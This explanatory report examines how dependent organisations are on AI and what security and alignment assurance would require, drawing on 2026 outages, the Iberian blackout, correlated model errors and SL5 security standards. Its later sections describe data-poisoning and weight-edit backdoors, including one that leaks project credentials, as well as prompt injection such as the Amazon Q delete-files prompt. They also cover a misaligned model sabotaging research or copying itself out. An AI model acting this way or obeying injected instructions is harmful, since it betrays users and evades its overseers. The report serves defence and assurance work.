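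### The outages of November 2026

That outage was one of several within a week, and many people suspected AI, though the known facts mostly suggest other causes. Microsoft traced its failure to a software defect it had introduced in July. The defect stayed hidden until a routine shift of Teams traffic overloaded the affected servers while about 14 percent of capacity was already offline. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of those servers had stopped responding. *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the failure lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes.

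On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States after a contractor installed a new router and excess traffic destabilised old telecommunications equipment. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the halt. Some radar and radio links kept working, so controllers could safely land the aircraft already in the air. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause and that the FAA's administrator saw "zero evidence of anything AI-related". Both findings are preliminary.

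AI played an indirect part in at least one failure. The National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal communications system while applying patches for a flaw that researchers had found with heavy AI assistance. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) describes this as the only recent outage that anyone has explicitly and publicly tied to AI. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also blamed botched patches for that week's bank outages. But JPMorgan Chase attributed its failure to a software bug in its hardware. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found no public evidence that patches for AI-discovered flaws caused all the incidents, according to Inc. Russia.

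Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Qualys cited in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026). Companies often install emergency patches within hours, without full testing. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* argues that finding the flaws may have prevented something worse. That may be true even if the patches caused outages. In neither case did a service fail because an AI system it needed had stopped.

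It's also doubtful that outages became much more common. Rob Karas, a CISA official, said on 18 November that his team had compared the previous week with the 52 weeks before it and found outages "up a little bit", but not significantly (MeriTalk, 2026). He gave no figures in these spoken remarks. Outages can also do more harm without becoming more frequent, and Karas singled out the flight halt and the Microsoft failure as big events.

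### How fallbacks wither

An organisation that uses an AI system can become dependent on it without anyone deciding that it should. The time until a substitute is working (*R* in the previous section) gets longer even though the AI hasn't changed. A team that did the work by hand last month can take over again within the hour, but one that last did it three years ago may need weeks of practice and will have lost some of its members.

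People can lose skills quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

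The study is valuable because it tests the fallback, a doctor working with the AI switched off. It was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients or other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall. It also covers only one narrow visual skill. Still, a drop of six percentage points within months casts doubt on the assumption that experts will stay ready to take over.

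Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, weakens a fallback even when skilled people are still available. Americans for Responsible Innovation relies on Goddard and colleagues' review of 74 studies, which dates from 2012 and so covers older decision aids. In the few studies they could pool, wrong advice from the system made a wrong decision 26 percent more likely. It is unclear whether language models make this bias better or worse. They can explain their advice, which gives the user something to check, but they also explain wrong advice fluently.

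Organizations can also lose experienced staff. CISA has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, and Mother Jones notes that money won't bring back their experience. Those losses came from cuts, not automation, but an employer that stops replacing staff because AI does their work faces the same problem when it needs them back. AI can also increase the need for staff. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

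### Which domains show what

On this evidence, no domain had clearly become dependent on frontier models by November 2026, though two relied on them. Older specialised systems are often more deeply embedded than language models, which get more attention.

| Domain | Frontier models | Older, specialised AI | What would show dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military intelligence | Reliance | Use in maintenance and logistics | An exercise without any language model in which analysts miss urgent threats |
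| Electricity | Use, mostly as an adviser | Probably reliance in analysing equipment data | Operators unable to run the grid safely with the models off |
| Finance | Use | Reliance, close to dependence in fraud screening | Unacceptable losses on a day with only fixed rules |
| Health care | Use | Use, with early signs of lost skill | Unaided doctors falling below the accepted standard |
| Software | Reliance in some teams | Use in security monitoring | Developers unable to repair urgent faults unaided |

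The judgement about the military is the least certain. Military analysts may already depend on having some frontier model, and the Pentagon's move from one supplier to others would have hidden that dependence. Software teams are easier to assess, since any team could turn off its AI assistants for a week and record what it failed to finish.

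## How far the comparison with a power grid holds

On the evidence so far, AI is not yet as critical as the power grid, because most organisations could get through a day without their language models but few could do so without electricity.

### How a grid fails

A grid stores very little electricity, so at every moment power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use. If they produce too little, the frequency of the current, normally 50 hertz in Europe, falls. Operators also have to keep the voltage within limits. Automatic protection disconnects generators when conditions could damage them, but each disconnection changes the conditions for the remaining generators, so one failure can cause the next. Engineers call this a cascade.

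The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal was Europe's most severe in over 20 years. It affected around 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. A 49-member panel of grid operators and regulators wrote the official inquiry report, the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) of ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators.

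Voltage in Spain began to fluctuate noticeably at about 10:30 that morning. Shortly after noon, power also started to swing back and forth across the European grid. Spanish and French operators damped the swings, partly by connecting extra lines and reducing the flow between the two countries. These two steps lightened the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the operating range.

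At 12:32:57 a transformer in the Granada region disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later, solar plants producing 727 megawatts in Badajoz disconnected, followed by wind and solar plants producing another 928 megawatts in five provinces. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, a component of alternating current that does no useful work but affects voltage. Without them the voltage rose further, which caused more plants to disconnect.

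By 12:33:18 Spain had lost 2.5 gigawatts of generation and Portugal none, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier findings. That was only about a tenth of Spain's demand, which Digital Substation puts at 25.6 gigawatts. The whole Iberian system collapsed at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the first disconnection, according to a preliminary chronology by ENTSO-E (2025). The problem was high voltage, which tends to rise further when customers are disconnected. Automatic defences had disconnected customers to bring demand down to supply, which is the right response to a shortage.

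The inquiry found no single cause. Spain's renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and some conventional plants deviated from the rules. Staff had to manually connect the equipment that absorbs reactive power, and about 42 percent of its capacity was still unconnected at 12:32. Many plants also had protection settings that did not follow the rules or did not suit the system.

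Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reports that it had restored 99.95 percent of demand by 07:00.

Services that run on electricity failed more gradually. Kehoe (2025), in *How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse*, tracked how many phones had no signal. Mobile sites with little backup power shut down within half an hour, while larger ones ran on batteries for four to eight hours. By late evening, more than half of users across large parts of Spain had no signal. Even Morocco, which kept its electricity, had slower internet because some of its operators route their international traffic through Spain. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* estimates that Spanish households spent 34 percent less than expected that day, though they made up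 for more than half of the shortfall within two days.

### Where AI is like a grid, and where it isn't

AI resembles a grid in that a few suppliers serve many sectors. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that a vulnerability in one company's model can spread through all the software others build on it. *SoK* adds that such cascades can pass between organisations through shared models, data and automation, so a map of physical connections would not show them. Cascades also happen inside a single provider, as when Microsoft overloaded its servers by shifting Teams traffic.

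AI providers, however, are much less tightly coupled than power stations. The rise in voltage reached every generator in Spain, whereas a crash in one AI company's data centre doesn't directly affect its rivals' servers. Many of its customers might still switch to those rivals, which could then run short of chips. The rivals could queue requests, which a grid can't do with electricity.

AI users also have more alternatives when a service fails. A household has one set of power cables, but someone who wants a letter translated can open another company's chatbot in a minute. Replacing a deeply integrated system takes longer, as the Pentagon's seven-month move away from Claude showed. Many AI tasks can also be delayed. A bank can finish a report the next day, although it has to check card payments for fraud right away.

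Organisations can also prepare a local fallback using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. A hospital could keep one on its own servers, much as it keeps a diesel generator. A generator supplies the same electricity as the grid, but a local model may do the work less well than the model it replaces, so the hospital would have to test it beforehand.

The clearest difference is that AI depends on a grid that can still run without frontier models. Kehoe reports that the Iberian blackout knocked Spanish data centres and routers offline. CaixaBank Research found that online spending fell even in parts of Spain that kept their power, probably because servers on the mainland were down.

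If grid operators came to depend on AI, the grid and the AI could block each other's recovery. After a total collapse, operators need power stations that can start without outside electricity. Portugal's two such plants started only at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts. If operators could no longer manage such a restart without a model that ran in a data centre on the same grid, they would have to restore power to the data centre before they could use the model.

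### Four ways an AI system can fail

A grid usually fails by stopping. An AI system can stop too, but it can also fail in three ways that leave the service running.

| Failure | What users notice | What would end the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It stops | Errors or no answer, at once | A working fallback |
| Someone steals its weights | Nothing, because the original still works | Very little, once the thief has a copy |
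| Someone covertly alters it | Often nothing until a bad result comes to light | Detection, then a clean copy |
| It pursues something its principals did not intend | Often nothing until a bad result comes to light | Detection, then retraining or a different system |

The harm from theft comes from what the thief does with the copy, which may include studying it for weaknesses that the original shares. The theft itself does not make the service worse for users. The last two failures matter most to anyone who relies on the system, because it gives wrong answers while appearing to work.

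Grid failures are easier to detect than errors in an AI model's output. On 28 April, people in Spain knew within seconds that the grid had failed, and a cheap meter can show whether the voltage and frequency are right. No such meter exists for a medical summary or a code review. To check one, somebody has to work out the right answer, which is often the work the model was supposed to save them. Grids do have hidden faults, such as Spain's unsuitable protection settings, but the blackouts they cause are obvious.

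Suppose 500 companies use the same model to review new code, and an attacker alters it to overlook one kind of flaw. It still catches everything else, so its customers are satisfied. If somebody discovers the change after six months, engineers may be able to restore a clean copy within hours, but the companies have to recheck six months of code. Now suppose nobody attacked the model, and it overlooks the flaws because training made it favor quick approvals. The companies have the same code to recheck, and there may be no clean copy to restore.

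### Common-mode failure

Using several providers can help with both kinds of failure, because users can switch when one provider stops and compare answers to catch a hidden error. But this works only if the providers fail at different times or in different ways. In a common-mode failure, a shared cause makes several supposedly separate systems fail at once, whereas in a cascade, one system's failure causes the next.

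Suppose three providers are each down 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, all three will be down at once for about 4 seconds a year (0.005 × 0.005 × 0.005 of the year). But if 5 percent of each provider's downtime has a cause that takes down all three together, that alone produces about 2.2 hours of simultaneous downtime a year (0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025 of the year).

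A small shared part of the downtime thus makes joint outages about 2,000 times longer. Using three providers still cuts the downtime from 44 hours to 2.2, but a fourth exposed to the same shared cause would hardly help, because those 2.2 hours would remain. In this example, shared causes would have to account for less than one part in 40,000 of each provider's downtime to cause less joint downtime than coincidence does. The Cloudflare fault that blocked both ChatGPT and Claude in November 2025 suggests that the shared fraction is much higher for real providers.

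### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, pairs drawn from 71 models matched 60 percent of the time, against a third of the time for random choices among the wrong options. On a second set of 12,032 questions, pairs drawn from 349 models matched 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

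This affects the use of one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of the overlap may reflect weak applications.

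Assuming that models choose wrong answers at random overstates how closely their errors are linked, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who have never met may fall for the same trick question. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answers. They gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each, and scored shared errors on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is the maximum.

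They also estimated how different the models were by compressing their replies to 100 open-ended prompts, since compression can detect shared patterns in text. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared errors, and the most different pairs scored 0.086. Whether two models' replies meant similar things made almost no difference. Choosing models that write differently might therefore roughly halve the excess, but Tieman and Markou did not test whether this makes a combined system more reliable. Their correction also removes some overlap caused by tempting wrong answers, which still matters to a hospital that gets the same wrong answer from three models.

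Comparing models in pairs can understate how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 percent, compared with the 2.3 percent predicted from pairwise correlations. The margin of error is wide because there were only 17 such problems, and the result did not hold in other subjects. In medicine, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three models and found that all three gave the same wrong answer on about 6 percent of questions, so a majority vote would have approved those answers.

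Other results are more encouraging. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. But it also cites a study in which combining models helped less than half as much as expected if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions.

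The measured overlap also depends on who grades the answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on 41 questions. The average correlation between their results was 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 after a provisional review of the grades.

Models from different companies clearly don't fail independently, but it is uncertain how many of their failures are shared. These figures measure wrong answers on tests, so none of them can replace the 5 percent in the outage example, and they provide little information about tampering or misalignment. Using several suppliers probably protects better against a backdoor in one company's model than against ordinary mistakes, unless the attacker planted the backdoor in data that several companies use. It would protect less against misalignment that came from training methods the companies share.

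### What this means for the six premises

The comparison most strongly supports premise 3, that users will share failures. A few suppliers already serve many sectors, and switching between them protects users less than one might expect from the number of suppliers.

The comparison also supports premise 6, but through the differences between AI and a grid. Power customers mainly need the supply to stay on at the right voltage and frequency. A model could be just as available and still be working for an attacker or towards the wrong goal. AI would therefore need other kinds of evidence as well, but the comparison doesn't show how likely such failures are.

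The blackout offers some support for premise 5, since a requirement gives little assurance unless somebody checks that operators meet it. Spain had rules on voltage control and protection settings, but many plants deviated from them, and ENTSO-E found that power stations that did not meet one voltage rule faced no economic consequence.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 need separate evidence. No AI outage so far has done harm on the scale of the Iberian blackout (premise 1). The phone masts' batteries show that a fallback can run out within hours, but not that organisations will stop maintaining ways to work without AI (premise 2). The grid comparison also doesn't show how soon AI will become as hard to do without as the grid (premise 4).

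## What security assurance would require

Security assurance for a critical AI system means evidence that attackers can't steal it, corrupt it or shut it down. Engineers divide security into confidentiality, meaning that only authorised people can read or copy the system; integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it without permission; and availability, meaning that it works when its users need it.

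All three apply to a model's weights and training data, to the serving system (the computers and software that run the model for users), and to the emails, web pages and files an agent reads.

| | Confidentiality fails when | Integrity fails when | Availability fails when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | A thief copies them | Someone edits them to add a hidden behaviour | The developer loses every usable copy |
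| Training data | An outsider reads private records in it | Someone plants misleading examples | The developer loses it and cannot retrain |
| Serving system | An intruder reads customers' requests | An intruder swaps in another model | A fault or an attack stops it |
| Agent's inputs | The agent sends private files to an outsider | An attacker hides instructions in a document | The agent can't reach the records it needs |

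### Why theft drew attention first

Much of the work on AI security has focused on keeping weights confidential. The economic reason, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, is that frontier weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce but are easy for a thief to use. Weights are also unusually practical to defend because they run to terabytes, which makes them impossible to memorise and hard to smuggle out unnoticed.

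Theft also removes the developer's control over how people use the model. A company can refuse dangerous requests on its own servers, but CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. A research group led by Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, did this to Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

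An attacker can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

A model's integrity matters more once others depend on it, because the harm from corruption grows with every user who acts on its answers. Theft does about as much harm however few customers the model has. Nevo notes that the share of companies using AI to manage their cybersecurity rose from 17 percent in May 2023 to 55 percent in August 2024. If someone tampered with those systems, companies would be less safe for having relied on them. A hospital that relies on a model has little stake in whether a foreign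 state has a copy, but it badly needs to know that the model it is using is the one the developer tested.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* set out five security levels. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, describes the levels roughly as follows:

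1. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops individuals who try their luck, using protections most companies already have.
2. SL2 stops opportunists, such as ransomware gangs and mass phishing campaigns, that attack whoever is easiest.
3. SL3 stops well-resourced groups that aren't states. His example is Lapsus$, which stole source code from Microsoft in 2022, mostly by tricking people.
4. SL4 stops most moderately resourced state operations, including those of a top state for which the company is a low priority.
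5. SL5 stops the most capable states when they badly want what the company has.

Since each level describes an attacker, a company can slip to a lower one without changing anything, simply because attackers improve.

Some people doubt that SL5 is possible because they think a determined state will get in anyway. Ladish's examples support them. Chinese hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter, partly by breaking into less secure contractors, and took 22 million US government personnel records. Ladish thinks advanced states can compromise almost any target, but that doing so is expensive. A previously unknown software flaw can cost millions of dollars to find, and the attacker risks losing it with each use, so even rich states have to choose their targets.

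Better security would therefore reduce the number of successful attacks, though a leading AI company would probably be near the top of any state's list of targets. The doubters' case is strongest for theft, since the attacker needs to succeed only once and the victim can't take the copy back. Tampering is harder to sustain because the attacker has to stay unnoticed for as long as the change is meant to work. Gekker and colleagues report that the experts behind *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage as the most important priority, which suggests that they don't expect defences alone to suffice.

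### The SL5 standard

RAND's levels describe a goal but don't specify what a company should build to reach it. In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that works with AI companies, chipmakers and government specialists, published a first draft of a standard that does. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. These experts are years ahead of public knowledge and can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

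The draft contains 43 controls in ten families, ranging from access control and staff vetting to supply chains and communications. It is an overlay, a set of additions to an existing standard, here the NIST catalogue SP 800-53. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a company that met all 43 controls would still need many others to reach SL5.

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. Inside it, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves". Each enclave sits within a single facility and runs only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the limit is *B* bytes per second, a thief needs at least *S*/*B* seconds to send them out. At 100 kilobytes per second, sending out two terabytes would take about 230 days, yet the same link could carry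 roughly 100,000 characters of English text every second.

A limit on outgoing data protects a model's weights even if nobody notices a theft in progress, but only while the weights are much larger than the output the model has to send. A service with millions of customers sends far more text, and a limit high enough to allow that would protect the weights much less.

Other controls are designed on the assumption that some defences will fail. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose it. Racks that process the most sensitive models need shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion. Nobody may be alone in the protected areas, and staff with the highest level of access undergo new checks every 13 months.

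Companies can't add much of this at short notice. The protected rooms need continuous shielding in the walls, floor and ceiling, which is best built in from the start. Chips need security features that their makers must include before finalising the design. Thiergart and colleagues point out that some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor, and that commercial designs aren't meant to resist physical attack. The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to, so it argues for starting now on account of these lead times.

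Nevo uses the same idea of an option to answer the objection that security slows research, since developing the tools slows nobody down until a company deploys them. That is true, but deployment would restrict how researchers work. The draft bans interactive programming inside the enclaves and requires large transfers between them to travel on encrypted physical media, which may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Researchers could work more freely in the wider SL5 network, where AI-written experiments can run in confined environments without full human review, but a company using SL5 would probably still work more slowly.

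The cost is also substantial. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he stressed that he had no careful estimate. Nevo puts full-scale government-owned facilities at tens of billions of dollars. A company that paid alone would fall behind its rivals, so both want the government to share the cost. Whether the expense is justified depends on how much harm a failure could do, and few people would want to spend this much to protect an assistant that drafts doctors' notes.

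The draft also fits critical services less well than its name suggests. Its main use case is an AI company close to automating its own research. Because the network has no outside connections, a bank or a hospital couldn't send requests to a model inside it. The standard could protect the original weights and the training process, but the copies that serve customers would have to run somewhere less isolated. The small pilot facilities that Nevo proposes for government clients' sensitive work come closer to what a critical service needs.

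This revision of the draft has two other gaps that directly affect assurance. First, it includes no mitigations specific to misaligned AI, although the authors recognise that a misaligned model could act as a kind of insider by sabotaging research or copying itself out. They expect many of the defences against states to help. Second, it lets a company's own security chief certify that its facilities comply. The authors ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It probably doesn't give enough for a system that outsiders depend on, because they would again have only the vendor's claim.

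### Standards for other AI data centres

Most AI data centres will not try to reach SL5, and the standards they already follow suit them poorly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed widely used security standards and found that they were not designed for AI training. For example, conventional defences inspect traffic entering or leaving a data centre, but training sends enormous volumes of data between chips inside it, often too fast to inspect.

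The think tank also found too little protection for checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training to recover from crashes. Checkpoints are portable, so a thief may prefer them to the finished weights, and a saboteur can alter one before training resumes. The think tank recommends overlays on existing standards, as the SL5 draft does. Its analysis covers only data centres where a single owner trains frontier models, so it doesn't settle how to protect data centres that serve customers.

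The law firm Wiley Rein summarises NIST's draft SP 800-239 in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The draft addresses the computing environment, including data centres that several customers share. Its list of threats includes distillation, poisoned training data, insiders and hardware that silently corrupts data. It recommends that a person approve critical steps, such as putting a model into production. It leaves buildings, power, cooling, supply chains and staff to a related initiative, so it omits much of what the SL5 draft treats as most urgent.

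NIST's guidance is voluntary, but Wiley Rein notes that earlier NIST publications became conditions of government contracts. If this guidance did too, many suppliers of AI services would have to meet a common baseline, though one well below SL5.

### How attackers corrupt a model

An attacker can corrupt a model before anyone uses it. Developers collect much of their training data from the web, so an attacker can publish text there and hope it ends up in the training set. This attack, called data poisoning, can make a model worse in general or plant a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular phrase or pattern appears, and then does what the attacker wants.

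Someone who can edit a model's weights can compromise it more directly. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers then ran the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's tool for coding agents. When the backdoor's trigger appeared, the model disclosed the credentials of the project it was working on.

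An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing a tiny fraction of a model's parameters. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe developed BadEngram, an attack on the built-in memory from which some newer models retrieve learned information. In a controlled experiment, they planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of the model's parameters. In a separate test, they confined a backdoor to the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

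In both studies, the researchers could freely modify the model. An attacker would find it much harder to modify a closed model, whose weights sit on the developer's servers. The studies therefore don't show that anyone has corrupted a frontier model, but they show why its users couldn't rule out corruption by watching the model's behavior.

Testing is a poor way to find a hidden trigger because the tester doesn't know what to look for. If one in a billion ordinary requests contains the trigger, a million random tests would have only about a 0.1 percent chance of including it. In joint guidance reported by Help Net Security, Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise companies to establish where a model came from before they study its behaviour. The developer can cryptographically sign the model file, and the signature check fails if anyone later changes even one weight.

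A signature protects against tampering after release, but it can't show that the training data was clean. The developer would need records of where the data came from and who could change it, and a way to screen the data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that fixing this will take research breakthroughs.

### Instructions hidden in an agent's inputs

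An attacker who can't reach the weights or the training data can still hide instructions in material that an agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Rescorla gives the example of a malicious email that makes an email assistant send the user's other messages to the attacker. This vulnerability is hard to remove because a language model reads its instructions and its data as the same kind of text.

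The Amazon Q incident of July 2025 was a supply-chain attack that used a malicious prompt. Amazon keeps the code for its coding assistant's extension in a public repository, where outsiders can propose changes. An attacker exploited excessive permissions in Amazon's build process to insert a prompt telling the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon then released the extension with the prompt inside, but a syntax error kept it from running.

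The attacker left the model's weights and training data intact, so no test of the model itself would have found anything wrong. Checking that the extension came from Amazon wouldn't have helped either, because Amazon had published it. A review before release should have caught the attacker's change, and tighter permissions in the build process would have kept it out. Users could have limited the damage by keeping backups and requiring approval before the assistant deleted anything.

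Rescorla writes that nobody knows how to secure agents completely, so current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. Evidence about a critical agent therefore has to cover not only its model but also its permissions and the people who can change its software.

### Keeping the service running

Iran's March 2026 strikes on Amazon data centres in the Emirates showed that the buildings behind a cloud service can be military targets, which encryption and staff vetting cannot protect from missiles. Iran attacked more than one site in the country, so a backup a few kilometres away may not be enough. To assure the availability of a critical AI service, its operator would need to show that distant sites could take over if one failed, preferably by switching one off as a test.

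Redundancy requires spare capacity. If a service runs on *n* equal sites and has to survive the loss of one without turning users away, each site can use at most (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity in normal times. That is 67 percent with three sites and 90 percent with ten. The owner has to pay for the idle chips and, because computing is in demand, has a reason to rent them out instead. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that the United States needs more data centres for redundancy, which requires faster permits and more electricity.

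Redundancy conflicts with confidentiality, so protecting a model's weights can make its service less dependable. Every site that can run the model needs a copy of the weights, which gives a thief another place to steal them. The SL5 draft allows several enclaves, but staff would have to carry large updates between them on physical media. The draft also uses encryption devices that cut the connection when they fail, which keeps data from leaking but can cause an outage. It leaves open how to provide backups for these devices.

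### Where the laboratories stand

Outsiders can only estimate how well the leading AI companies protect their models. In February 2024, Ladish's informed guess was that most were between SL2 and SL3. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it. In August 2025, Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top state's best efforts.

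The companies' published commitments were modest at the time. Nevo notes that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He found no commitment to concrete security measures in OpenAI's framework, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that OpenAI's security principles lack accountability and are too general to place on any security level. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which the company first applied to a model in May 2025, was not designed to stop states that specifically target the company.

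These judgements may be out of date, since the companies have been investing in security. Anthropic's team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024, and senior security staff from both Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft.

Recent criminal cases show that insiders remain a threat. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that police arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 for allegedly hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. In January, a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. Neither case involved model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that such thefts are hard to prevent because a research idea isn't confined to a single file that can be secured, and a short conversation can reveal it.

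None of the estimates above rests on a published audit, so they give customers little assurance. Assurance may improve first at the lower security levels. The programme of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) included a RAND standard for SL3 alongside the SL5 overlay. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command attack the most important systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and the credentials of real employees. The results would probably have to stay secret, but an independent body could tell hospitals and power companies whether the defences had held.

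## What alignment assurance would require

A model can ignore its instructions even if no attacker has tampered with it. Alignment assurance is justified confidence that a model will keep to its instructions and limits in real use, including under pressure or attack. Good behaviour in tests is evidence, but alignment assurance also covers situations that nobody has tested.

### How many nines

Each extra nine of Barak's "robust reasonable compliance" cuts the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten. If an agent pays 200,000 invoices a year for a hospital, three nines (99.9% compliance) would let it break the rules on 200 of them. At seven nines, it would break the rules on one invoice every 50 years, on average.

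Barak says in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that nobody yet knows how to reach a required number of nines of reliability, or how to find the contradictions in a specification automatically. He hopes that developers will be able to increase reliability by putting more resources into safety as the stakes rise. His later essay, *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, compares this with cryptography, where the attacker's chance of success falls exponentially as the key gets longer. He says it is still unknown whether alignment will scale that well.

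The cost of greater reliability depends heavily on how quickly the failure rate falls with spending. If each additional $1 million cuts the failure rate tenfold, a developer that has spent $1 million to reach three nines of reliability needs $4 million more to reach seven. If each tenfold cut instead requires ten times the total budget, the developer needs $10 billion in total.

Barak worries more about partial success than total failure. Models could become reliable enough that people deploy them and discover the damaging edge cases too late.

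### What a clean test record can prove

Each additional nine of reliability takes many more trials to confirm by testing. If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, and uses are independent, its chance of getting through *N* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, or about *e*⁻ᵖᴺ for small *p*.

To be 95 percent confident that a system fails in fewer than 1 in *n* trials, a tester needs to see about 3*n* independent trials without a failure. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in *n* would pass *N* trials in a row with a probability of about *e*^(−*N*/*n*), which falls to 5 percent when *N* = *n* × ln 20, or about 3*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

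For Barak's aviation figure of one fatal accident in 16 million flights, the rule requires about 48 million flights without a fatal accident. If one occurs, the requirement rises to about 76 million.

Individual aircraft systems face a stricter standard. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Testing whether a system meets that target would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

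In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish the low failure rates that life-critical software requires. Running several versions of a program side by side doesn't solve this, because someone would first have to show that the versions fail independently.

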